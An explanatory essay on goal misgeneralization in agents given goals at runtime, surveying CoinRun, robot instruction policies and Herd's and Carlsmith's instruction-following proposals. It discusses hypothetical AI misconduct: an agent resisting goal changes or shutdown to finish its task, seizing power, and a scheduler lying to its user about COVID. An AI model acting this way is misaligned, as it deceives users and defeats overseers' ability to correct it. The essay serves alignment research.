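# Misread Goals in AI Agents That Are Told What to Do at Runtime

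## Why give an agent its goal as an input

An AI agent is a system that acts in a game, on a computer or through a robot's motors, and most current agents learn how to act through training. Developers can fix the goal during training by rewarding one outcome until the agent reliably brings it about. They can also train the agent to pursue whatever goal it receives as part of its input at runtime, such as the coordinates of a target, a picture of the desired result or an English sentence. Examples include a robot that fetches whichever object its owner names and a software agent that starts from a typed brief.

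Giving an agent its goal as an input is convenient. Agents also sometimes come out of training with a goal that nobody intended, and some AI safety researchers think putting the goal in the input might prevent this. But the agent still has to learn how to turn the input into behavior, and it can learn that wrongly too.

### The coin at the end of the level

A policy is the learned function that chooses an agent's actions from what it observes. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In reinforcement learning, the environment responds to the agent's actions with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward. This average is taken over the training distribution, which is the situations the agent meets in training, weighted by how often each occurs. Training therefore does not directly shape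 what the policy does off-distribution, in situations unlike the ones in training.

The standard demonstration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

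Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often the agent collected the coin. Their agent trained on 100,000 levels, and in 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins it collected the coin 59.13% of the time. A script that only moves or jumps to the right collected it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

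"Run to the right" is an outsider's guess at what the agent had learned. It could have been heading for the wall instead. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the critic (the part of the training system that estimates future reward) gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

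This is goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit of an unintended goal off-distribution, after training with correct feedback. Armstrong and colleagues give a compact formal version. Let R be the reward the designers intended, E the training environments and E′ the test environments, and write π_R for a policy that maximizes R. An agent with policy π misgeneralizes if there is some other reward R′ such that

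in E: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in E′: π ≈ π_R′, while π_R′ and π_R come apart.

The agent behaves as if it is maximizing R′ in both training and test, but R′ agrees with R only in training. In CoinRun, R rewards touching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end of the level. On the training levels these happen together, so the agent could not learn from any amount of reward there which of the two was being rewarded.

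The word "competent" excludes agents that break down. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls this kind of failure capability misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both this failure and goal misgeneralization. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that bot and collected so many penalties that it scored worse than an agent that did nothing, even though it could observe its own reward.

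The "correct feedback" clause distinguishes these failures from those caused by a badly designed reward. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people trained to grab a ball by rating its attempts. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. Unlike in CoinRun, the feedback rewarded the wrong behavior.

Shah and colleagues also widened the definition beyond reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of asking a user for two unknown values and then evaluating an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before answering. A system meets their definition if its behavior fits the wrong goal well and it is able to pursue the right one. It doesn't need an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue one.

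*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can fail to weed out a policy that pursues a stand-in goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent can do well there by the stand-in goal and badly by the true one. Suppose a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best possible average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere can meet this standard, because even total failure on the distinguishing levels lowers its average return by at most α. The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass, and whether training produces one depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

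One obvious fix is to make distinguishing levels more common in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved generalization. Their maze agent needed more variation. It had learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese always was, and it kept relying on location until the cheese was placed across a fairly large region during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search for such levels with an adversary that picks those where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible play. They prove that an ideal version of this training rules out misgeneralization across the levels the adversary can choose, though the practical versions they tested sometimes still failed. Their method also assumes that developers can train in the distinguishing situations and have a correct reward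 there.

A goal absorbed in this way is a hidden objective that appears in no input, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it from the agent's behavior or internals. Retraining does not reliably remove it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on one object and then on another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

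### Training with the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), takes a goal g as input along with the state s. It is supposed to act differently in the same state when given a different goal. The idea goes back at least to the early 1990s.

At the start of each episode, the training program draws a starting state and a goal, and keeps the goal fixed until the episode ends. The policy receives the current state and the goal at every step. The reward also depends on the goal. A common rule gives −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal, and 0 once it has. As Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues note in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), maximizing return under this rule amounts to minimizing the number of steps.

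An untrained agent almost never reaches the goal, so under this rule every reward it sees is −1 and it has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the goal is some target row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so random flipping will not find the right one.

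The remedy in Hindsight Experience Replay, hindsight relabeling, treats the state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Suppose the agent plays an episode under goal g and misses. The program stores every step along with g and the reward. It then takes the final state as a substitute goal g′, recomputes the reward for each step under g′, and stores the episode a second time. The learning algorithm trains on both copies, so a failed attempt at g also serves as a successful demonstration of how to reach g′. The paper compares this to a hockey shot that misses to the right but would have been good if the net had been further over.

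Relabeling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do. It requires a learning algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose (an "off-policy" algorithm). In the bit-flipping problem, a standard algorithm of the time could solve versions with up to 13 bits without relabeling and up to 50 with it. Training with relabeling also taught a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions, using only a success-or-failure signal.

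Relabeling also makes it easy to train on varied goals, because every episode supplies them automatically. Developers who train only on a fixed set of recordings use it for the same reason. Andrychowicz and colleagues add that, with a powerful enough network, the agent can learn to reach goals it never saw in training. Giving an agent new goals at runtime relies on this generalization.

The program must be able to look at a state and work out a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial when goals are positions, but when they are sentences, something has to write them. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) used a model trained on images and text to describe afterwards what the agent had done, then used that description as the instruction. If the description were wrong, the agent would learn a wrong meaning, a risk that doesn't arise with coordinates.

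### Encoders, instructions and robots

Networks compute with numbers, so a goal has to become numbers before it can influence an action. The goal encoder is the part of the network that converts the goal into a vector, called the goal embedding. Sakib and colleagues write this as π(a | s, g) = h(I(s, φ(g))). Here φ turns the goal into an embedding, I combines the embedding with the state, and h picks the action, so the later stages depend on the goal only through φ(g). In the methods they survey, I joins the state and the embedding into one list of numbers and passes it through a small network.

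Developers can train the encoder in several ways. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), the encoder learns alongside the policy and is trained only to help predict the right action. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one encoder for goals and another for state-action pairs, and both output points in the same space. Training moves each pair's point towards the goals that the action later led to and away from other goals, so that a short distance indicates that the action leads to the goal.

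*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) first requires a goal embedding to be sufficient, meaning that it holds enough information for a policy acting on it to be optimal. If an embedding is not sufficient, the policy will at some point treat two different goals the same when they call for different actions. The paper proposes describing a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every other state.

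A policy whose goal input is a sentence is called an instruction-conditioned policy, and robotics adopted these for practical reasons. According to *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023), language was then the easier way for people to specify a task, but policies that learned by imitating experts under written instructions needed a human annotation for every recording and generalized poorly. Policies with non-verbal goals handled objects much better but gave people no easy way to say what they wanted.

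A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Like the bit-flipping agent, it is a goal-conditioned policy, but its encoder is far larger and its goals are far messier. In all these systems, the goal-to-behavior mapping is everything learned between the given goal and the agent's actions, including the encoder.

### The case for naming the goal

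The safety argument starts from CoinRun, where the coin and the right-hand wall always came together, so training could not separate them. Suppose instead that each level contains a coin, a gem and a door in different places, and the input names one of them. Running to the right then earns a reward only when the named object happens to be there. More generally, if training uses K goals equally often and no single behavior satisfies two of them, a policy that ignores its input succeeds at most one time in K. Absorbing a single goal is therefore not worthwhile, and the easiest way to get a high return seems to be to use g.

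This works only if each scene leaves several goals possible. If the surroundings alone reveal which goal the input will name, the goal is again tied to the surroundings, and a policy can ignore the input and perform just as well.

Giving an agent its goal as an input also lets the operator change the goal by typing a new one. An operator who dislikes what a CoinRun agent does has to retrain it, and Brown and Young's results suggest that old preferences may survive the retraining.

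The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) state this hope most strongly in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They consider agents built around a large language model, with goals and plans stored as readable text, and use two of Langosco and colleagues' experiments as test cases. In one, an agent trained where chests outnumbered keys and was rewarded only for opening chests. When moved to a maze with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent with the goal of opening chests would pick up only as many keys as it needed, because a model like GPT-4 can easily infer that keys are a means to opening chests.

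Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Their solution here is even simpler, which is to tell a language agent whether color or shape matters, even if the two have always gone together in its experience. This is an advantage over reward, which can't separate features that always occur together in training. But the solution assumes that "color" and "shape" mean the same thing to the agent as to the speaker, and for this the argument relies on the common sense of 2023 language models.

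Starace's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), makes a more cautious version of the argument. Starace treats a reward as a rather poor message about which task the designer has in mind, because it is a single number and quite different tasks can produce the same numbers throughout training. A sentence can carry more information, so it should leave fewer tasks for the agent to confuse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the language input as a way to shift the agent's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one explanation of the training data over another, towards the intended goal.

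Giving an agent its goal as an input tilts it toward that goal but doesn't guarantee that it will pursue it. Goal misgeneralization can still occur under the thesis's definition, which is that a policy misgeneralizes if it capably pursues a goal other than the one it was given and scores higher on that other goal.

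## The objection that the error moves into the reading of the goal

The CoinRun agent went wrong because two goals earned the same reward on every training level. An agent that is given its goal still has to learn what that input means from reward or demonstrations, and two meanings can fit that training equally well. According to the objection, supplying the goal therefore only moves the error from which goal the agent learns to how it interprets the goal it is given.

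### The argument in steps

1. The goal g affects what a goal-conditioned policy does only through the goal-to-behavior mapping, and the agent learns that mapping in training.
2. Training scores the mapping only on the pairs of state and goal that came up in training.
3. Unless those pairs include everything the agent will later meet, many mappings behave alike on all of them and differently elsewhere.
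4. Some of these mappings amount to competent pursuit of a goal other than g.
5. So an agent can do perfectly in training and later pursue something other than the goal it receives.

Premise 1 has exceptions. For example, a route planner does not learn what a destination is if its programmers wrote the test for "has arrived" by hand. But in a neural network policy, the goal affects the action only through a trained encoder and the layers after it. The language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe store their goals as readable text, but a trained model still has to interpret it.

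Premise 2 is about direct constraint. Adjusting a network to do better on one pair also changes what it does on others, which is why it generalizes, but the training program never checks those other pairs. Hindsight relabeling adds pairs with little extra work, but only for goals that the agent happened to reach.

Shah and colleagues use a version of premise 3 to explain misgeneralization in general. Two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. The network's inductive biases and chance, such as its random initial parameters, determine which setting results from training. This applies to any function from inputs to outputs, so it applies to a policy f(s, g) as much as to f(s). Adding g also makes the input space much larger. A thousand situations and a thousand goals make a million pairs, and people want runtime goals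 so that they can use pairs nobody has tried.

Chance can strongly affect which features an agent uses to recognize its goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed up the maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line, using more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. The preference came from the color channel (red, green or blue) that an agent had learned to use to detect its target. That choice was arbitrary and could change if the agent was retrained by the same procedure with a different random seed.

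### Ten scenes with six objects each

Suppose a robot arm is told which object to grasp in each of ten scenes, and each scene has six objects, making 60 pairs of scene and object. In training, each scene always comes with the same target, such as the mug in the first scene and the sponge in the second. "Grasp the named object" and "grasp this scene's usual object" therefore both score 100% in training. Over all 60 pairs, the first rule is always right, and the second is right on 10, or about 17%. On the other 50, an arm following the second rule grasps an object successfully, but it's the wrong one. An arm that had learned only the ten trained pairs and grasped at random otherwise would do better, getting about 18 of the 60 right.

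We can write the agent's reading as a function m(s, g), the goal that its behavior fits when it is in state s and receives goal g. If the agent reads the goal correctly, m(s, g) = g. Under the second rule, m(s, g) = u(s), where u(s) is the usual object in that scene. If the agent has a single hidden objective, m(s, g) is the same for every state and goal. The function only describes behavior, and no part of the network has to correspond to it.

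Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put the same problem in terms of information. Their subject is VLAs trained on recordings in which an operator repeats one task in one scene. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Then

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side is how much the action and the instruction reveal about each other beyond what the image reveals. The right-hand side is how uncertain the instruction remains given only the image. In the ten training scenes, the image determines the instruction, so both sides are zero. If all six targets came up equally often in every scene, the right-hand side would be log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and training could reward attention to the instruction.

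Lian and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on such data degenerates into one that acts on the image alone. This conclusion is stronger than the inequality supports. These quantities are averages over the training data, where the rule "grasp the named object" also gives zero because no scene appears with a second name. The inequality therefore shows only that the two rules can't be told apart on these data, and it leaves open which one the network learns.

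Their experiments do show that some training data give a policy little need to read its instructions. They trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. In three of its four suites, each scene has only one task, and the policy succeeded in 86% to 99.6% of attempts, compared with 92% to 98.8% for an ordinary VLA. In the fourth suite, several tasks share a scene, and success was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same result in that suite for a much smaller policy, whose success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark where the scene alone identifies the task, removing the instruction raised success by about 2.7 percentage points. These results don't show how a policy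 that does receive instructions would read them.

Varying the targets within each scene discourages the simplest wrong rule but doesn't exclude more complicated ones. If every scene has two targets that come up equally often, "grasp the usual object" scores only 50% in training, so the agent should learn to abandon it. But the agent could still learn to follow the instruction if it names one of the two objects trained in that scene, and otherwise grasp the usual one. That rule scores 100% in training and is right on 20 of the 60 pairs. Rules like this can fit the training data until it includes all 60 pairs.

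The patched rule is contrived, though, and few people would expect a network to learn it. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the rule "run right, except on levels like those" still fit the training data, but the agent generalized far better than before. Premise 3 can therefore be true even if most of the mappings that make it true don't matter in practice.

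Other rival readings are realistic. The arm might go to where the named object stood in training, which works as long as the object is still there. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found robot policies that did this, and others that repeated the scene's usual task. An arm that goes to the old place is still responding to its instruction, so showing that behavior changes with the instruction rules out only the readings that ignore it. *ReSteer* (2026) makes the same point about the measure I(ℓ; a | v), which is close to zero for a policy that ignores language but can be well above zero for one that responds to language and is consistently wrong.

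Varying the scenes and goals can't remove the reading "do whatever will count as success", because it agrees with the reward in every training episode. *Physics of RL* suggests that variety may even favor this reading. In its simple mathematical model of training, more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity can make it dominant even if it was improbable at the start. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason to doubt that adding more scenes and goals always brings the agent closer to the intended reading.

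### Two early demonstrations

Shah and colleagues' experiment with Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter language model that produced the question "What's 6?", was an early case of a system pursuing a different goal from the one in its input. Gopher's prompt gave the goal in two forms. The first was a description of a computer that can "evaluate linear expressions involving zero or more unknown variables", asks for any values it lacks, and answers once it has them. The second was the ten worked examples, all with two unknowns.

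The rules "ask for what is missing, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer" lead to the same behavior in all ten examples. They also agree when an expression has one unknown or three, and Gopher asked the right questions in those cases. They differ only when there are no unknowns, and that is when Gopher asked needless questions. Shah and colleagues measured this over 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. The ten examples serve as training here, although Gopher's parameters never changed. The description explicitly covered the case of no unknowns, so its wording did not cause the error. Gopher's behavior fit the pattern in the examples better than it fit the description.

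The Gopher result is good evidence that a model can follow a pattern in the examples instead of the stated goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens, partly because it came from one of several ideas the researchers tried. In a companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, they recall guessing that a model might come to value gathering information for its own sake if its task always required some. They tested this guess with the expression test, which "worked immediately". Other ideas needed a lot of adjustment or never worked. For example, they expected a model that summarized news articles to invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall it seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

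A commenter on the post objected that the case is just faulty pattern-matching, and that it is awkward to speak of a language model's "goals". Shah and colleagues' definition concerns only behavior and ability, so it can still apply if the cause is faulty pattern-matching. But the commenter has a point about the stakes, because a needless question about the number 6 does no harm, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Gopher would have worked around someone who tried to stop it from asking.

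Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, returned to reinforcement learning, using a simple environment in which an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain an agent's choice. Their tentative explanation, which they call implicit goal conditioning, is that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. In the notation above, m(s, g) depends on s as well as on g. If they are right, the environment acts as a second, unintended goal input. It would then be a mistake to look for one wrong goal that such an agent has learned, because the goal changes with details that the operator has no reason to watch.

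### Possible, as likely, or as dangerous

Someone who raises this objection may mean only that misreading is possible, or they may mean that it is as likely or as dangerous as goal misgeneralization was before the goal became an input. By itself, the numbered argument shows only that misreading is possible.

The possibility is real for actual networks. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Tom Goldstein and colleagues searched for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. They found such networks, usually with parameters similar to those that ordinary training produces, but they had to reward the network for failing on the new data. In the essay's illustrated example, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

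The number of wrong mappings that fit the training data does not show that the agent will probably learn one, because training does not pick at random among the functions that fit. In the example of the ten scenes, training leaves 50 pairs open and the arm could grasp any of six objects in each. So 6⁵⁰ mappings, about 8 × 10³⁸, fit the training data perfectly, and exactly one of them is right everywhere. The essay gives the example of a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible sums. The functions that get those 992 right and most of the others wrong vastly outnumber the ones that generalize, yet trained networks do generalize. The essay argues against the claim that AI systems will scheme against their developers, but its point about counting applies equally to misread goals.

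The failure of the counting argument doesn't make misreading unlikely either. In CoinRun the inductive bias favored the end of the level over the coin. Shah and colleagues' account of trained-in goals does not predict whether training will yield the intended goal or a wrong one. They also note that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often training yields a wrong goal.

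Training with several goals per scene penalizes every reading that ignores g, the goal given as an input. But the hope behind goal inputs seems to rely on what the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, whom the essay quotes, calls a "goal slot". This is a part of the system whose contents one can change, after which the rest of the system smoothly pursues the new goal. The essay argues that such a clean separation is inefficient, because the network has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and that training therefore tends to produce something more specialized. Training on many goals does reward some of this flexibility, but only across the goals that training includes. Designers can build an input for g into the network, but the network has to learn to treat it as a goal slot. How likely that is seems to be an empirical question about particular systems and their training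 data.

A misread goal is not inherently less dangerous than other wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent only causes accidents. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. If the scoring is systematically biased, better predictions make things worse because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal. The same reasoning applies when the scoring is off because the agent has misread its instruction.

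The harm a misreading causes depends on its kind. An agent that takes "mug" to mean "cup" is wrong about a few goals, and its operator may get the right result with another word. An agent with m(s, g) = u(s) does the same thing in a given scene whatever the operator types, so the operator is no better off than with a hidden objective. Shah and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which an AI scheduler learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user named Alice. When Alice asks for a video call instead, the scheduler tries to talk her out of it and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Her instruction is clear, but the scheduler treats it as an obstacle. The underdetermination argument is consistent with all of these errors and gives no reason to expect one over another. It therefore can't show that misread goals are as dangerous as hidden ones,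 especially if people can check and change a stated goal more easily than a hidden one.

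## The reply that a stated goal can be checked and changed

Some AI safety researchers accept that an agent can misread its instructions, but think this is a milder problem than a hidden objective because the operator knows what goal the agent received. If a robot takes "mug" to mean "cup", the operator can see that it has brought the wrong thing, and then describe the mug differently or call off the task.

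### What the operator can do with a goal on record

Langosco and colleagues could tell that their CoinRun agent was failing because they had written the reward and knew it was for getting the coin. A stranger watching a recording of the agent running to the right couldn't tell. If the recording included the instruction "get the coin", the stranger could see the mismatch, and so could a program that compares instructions with outcomes. But the comparison doesn't show what the agent took the instruction to mean, and it can't detect a misreading that leads to the same behavior as the right reading.

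The operator can also narrow the goal. Someone who tells a software agent to "sort out my trip" can add that it may book only refundable trains below a certain price, which limits the harm a wrong reading can do. An operator who withdraws the goal doesn't need to know how the agent misread it, although the agent still has to understand and obey the order to stop. An agent that uses language can restate its task and describe its plan before it acts, so the operator may catch a misreading in time.

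### "Do what I mean and check"

Seth Herd bases a safety proposal on the ability to check and change a stated goal. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he argues that the central goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be to do what the people in charge of it tell it to do. By AGI he means a system that pursues goals, reflects on itself and directs its own learning. The usual alternative is value alignment, or building a system that acts on its own understanding of what is good for people. Herd thinks instruction-following is easier because developers don't have to settle ethics for the whole future first. The system only has to work out what particular people mean by their requests.

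He calls this target "do what I mean and check", and his model for it is a good employee. Asked to prepare a report for the first time, the employee repeats back which report it is, where the information will come from and when it will be ready. An employee told to raise sales of one product doesn't do it by taking sales from another product, because the boss might not want that. An employee who is certain that the boss badly needs a vacation still asks before clearing the boss's calendar for a month.

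Herd separates understanding an instruction from being motivated to carry it out. By predicting text, as language models do, a system can learn what people tend to mean, but the motivation has to come from how developers build and train the rest of the system. In 2024 he estimated that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time. He thought this might be adequate if operators asked a lot of questions and were willing to shut the system down and re-engineer it.

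A year later he wrote that failing to obey even one instruction in a thousand seemed far too often for safety, though an agent with internal checks might tolerate more failures. These figures are informal and refer to different things, but they give an idea of how good the checks would have to be. If an agent misreads a fraction p of its instructions and checking catches a fraction d of the misreadings, then a fraction p(1 − d) of instructions go wrong unnoticed. To keep this below one in a thousand, the checks must catch more than 99% of misreadings when p is 10%, and more than 90% when p is 1%.

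Some of the checking could be automatic. In *My research agenda and work* (2026), Herd describes having a separate instance of the model review plans before the agent carries them out. This should help with careless errors, but it would probably help less with a misreading that came from training, because a second copy of the model is likely to misread the instruction the same way.

### How Herd's confidence changed

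Herd already had serious reservations in his 2024 essay. One was that an AGI might take its first understanding of "follow instructions" to an extreme, for example by seizing power so that nothing could stop it from carrying out its orders. It would then have misread the goal that is supposed to make all other misreadings correctable. Herd hoped operators could find such problems by questioning the system while it was still too weak to do much damage, so he thought the scheme might be unworkable if AI went from roughly human to far superhuman ability very quickly.

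Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, thought developers were more likely to try this approach, but that it was harder to make work. One of his reasons is that an operator may not be able to withdraw a goal. Current training rewards a model for carrying out the last instruction it received. A capable agent that cares most about fetching the coffee has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because if the goal changed, the coffee wouldn't get fetched. Herd proposes a ranked list of standing instructions, under which the agent should first shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, and only then pursue its current task. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack", and the agent would also have to interpret the list correctly.

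Another reason is that an agent can gradually change how it interprets its goals if it reasons about what they mean and remembers its conclusions. An operator who checked its understanding on Monday may then not know how it will interpret the same words on Friday. Herd expects these changes to be harder to predict when training has also taught the model to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, since those aims can conflict with following instructions.

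The 2025 essay mostly sets aside the possibility that training fails to make following instructions the system's strongest goal. One commenter objected that this ignored the main difficulties, and Herd agreed that he had set them aside on purpose. His argument is therefore mainly about what operators could do with a system that already tries to follow instructions, and it gives little reason to expect that training will produce one.

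By June 2026 Herd only "weakly" believed that the problems with instruction-following were easier in total than those with value alignment. He had also moved some of his hopes back towards value alignment, but for a political reason. An AI that reliably does what it is told gives enormous power to whoever controls it, and he had come to worry more about what those people might do.

### Carlsmith on tolerance for error

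Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a different reason to think that imperfect instruction-following could be safe. He responds to the argument that an AI's goals have to be exactly right because a very powerful system that optimizes for slightly wrong values will produce a future that people would find worthless. He accepts this for an AI with long-term aims of its own, but thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. Such an AI has to judge the actions available to it, which Carlsmith compares to classifying pictures.

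An image classifier can have a somewhat inhuman concept of a cat and still label almost every new photograph correctly. But if someone used that concept to search for the most cat-like image possible, the search would favor images that match the concept's oddities. Carlsmith makes the same point with two AIs that behave honestly throughout training. One is motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a similar concept that gives different answers in some unusual cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from going rogue, schmonesty may well do the same for the second, since it only has to rule out the dangerous actions that the AI has a chance to take.

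In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith adds that most of the worst actions, such as sabotage or directly harming people, would flagrantly contradict most reasonable instructions. A small misunderstanding would not make such actions look acceptable.

This seems right about the limits an operator places on an agent, but it applies less well to the task itself. Carlsmith expects people to want AIs that pursue long-term results when told to, such as making a lot of money over ten years. An agent that slightly misread such an instruction would optimize hard for the wrong result, so the error could grow just as it would with a hidden objective. The operator would then depend on the agent's limits to keep it correctable. Carlsmith worries that an agent optimizing this hard will look for ways around its limits, and he doesn't claim to have shown that good behavior in safe tests will carry over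 to dangerous situations. He does claim that nobody has made a good case that slightly wrong limits usually lead to catastrophe, whereas there are at least arguments that slightly wrong long-term values do.

### The problem with the word "mean"

Most of the limits on a task go unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to book a table doesn't add that it mustn't cancel other people's reservations to make room. The agent has to supply this limit itself, and some critics think that doing so reliably would require knowing everything the operator cares about.

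A commenter on Herd's 2025 essay argued that, because we want a system to do what we mean, the real target is what the operator's values imply that the operator meant. A system that understood those values perfectly and was motivated to act on them would be equivalent to one that shared them. On this view, instruction-following would be a form of value alignment and at least as hard.

*Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) develops the objection using the instruction "Optimize this processor", which leaves open how far to go and what trade-offs to accept. The AI can use its own judgment or ask. If it asks, the answer comes in ordinary language and contains new ambiguities, so at some point the AI has to stop asking and act. To choose that point well, it needs to know which remaining misunderstandings the developers would mind. The essay concludes that this process either goes wrong or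 leads to something like coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

The same essay describes a case in which a disgruntled programmer hijacks the channel that carries an AI's instructions. If the AI obeys, it seems to care more about the messages than about the people meant to send them. If it refuses, it must be judging what its developers want by some other means, which the developers can't inspect as easily. This is a problem for the claim that the goal is on record, because the text contains the whole goal only if the agent takes its instructions literally, and literal readings often miss what people want. The more an agent relies on what the operator probably meant, the more of its goal lies in its own model of the operator, which nobody can simply read.

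But the claim that perfect instruction-following is the same as sharing the operator's values is too strong. Another commenter on Herd's essay pointed out that people's behavior supports conflicting accounts of what they value. A smoker who keeps failing to quit may really want to smoke or may really want to stop. If the smoker asks for cigarettes, one agent might buy them and another might try to talk the smoker out of it, even if both understood the smoker equally well. The agents would differ in how far they defer to the request, and a developer can aim for deference without first settling what the smoker truly values.

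### How much understanding a check needs

Herd conceded to the first commenter that reading instructions perfectly would take a perfect understanding of the operator's values, but replied that instruction-following can tolerate an imperfect understanding because the operator can say more and the AI can ask questions. On this view, the agent only needs to notice when it might be wrong about something that matters.

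A simple rule shows how this could work. Let q be the agent's probability that its best reading is correct, L the cost of acting on a wrong reading, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

(1 − q)L > c

Suppose an operator says "clear my afternoon", and the agent is 95% sure that this means canceling the meetings. If a wrong cancellation takes an hour to repair and a question takes a minute to answer, the expected loss from acting is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, which is more than the minute a question takes, so the agent should ask. If the answer makes it 99% sure, the expected loss falls to 0.6 minutes and it should go ahead. The agent can therefore stop asking while some ambiguity remains. It still has to know something about the operator's values to estimate the loss from a mistake, but a rough idea of which mistakes would be serious is often enough.

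The rule works only if q is low when the agent is wrong. A policy that has learned the wrong meaning of a word may be just as confident in it as in the meanings it has learned correctly. If the agent in the example were wrong but 99.9% sure, it would cancel the meetings without asking. The agent also has to learn to ask, and Gopher's "What's 6?" shows that a model can learn to ask in the wrong circumstances. Gopher asked too often, but another model could just as well learn to ask too rarely.

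Having the agent restate its task helps only if the restatement exposes the error. An agent that takes "mug" to mean "cup" can truthfully report that it will fetch the mug, and the operator will approve. Herd suggests that the AI predict the outcome of major requests before acting, which works better here because "I'll bring the glass one by the sink" would reveal the mistake. But the prediction has to match what the agent will do, the operator has to recognize what is wrong with it, and there has to be time to answer. A commenter on the 2024 essay noted that "do what I mean and check" doesn't protect against dangers that move too fast for the operator to give instructions.

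### Where the two views part

The two views differ on whether checks will reveal a misreading. Herd's case relies on the agent expressing doubt, describing a plan that the operator can recognize as wrong, or making a visible mistake while the stakes are low. The objection to goal inputs concerns misreadings that fit everything seen so far. An agent with such a misreading may pass every check until it meets a situation where its reading and the intended one diverge.

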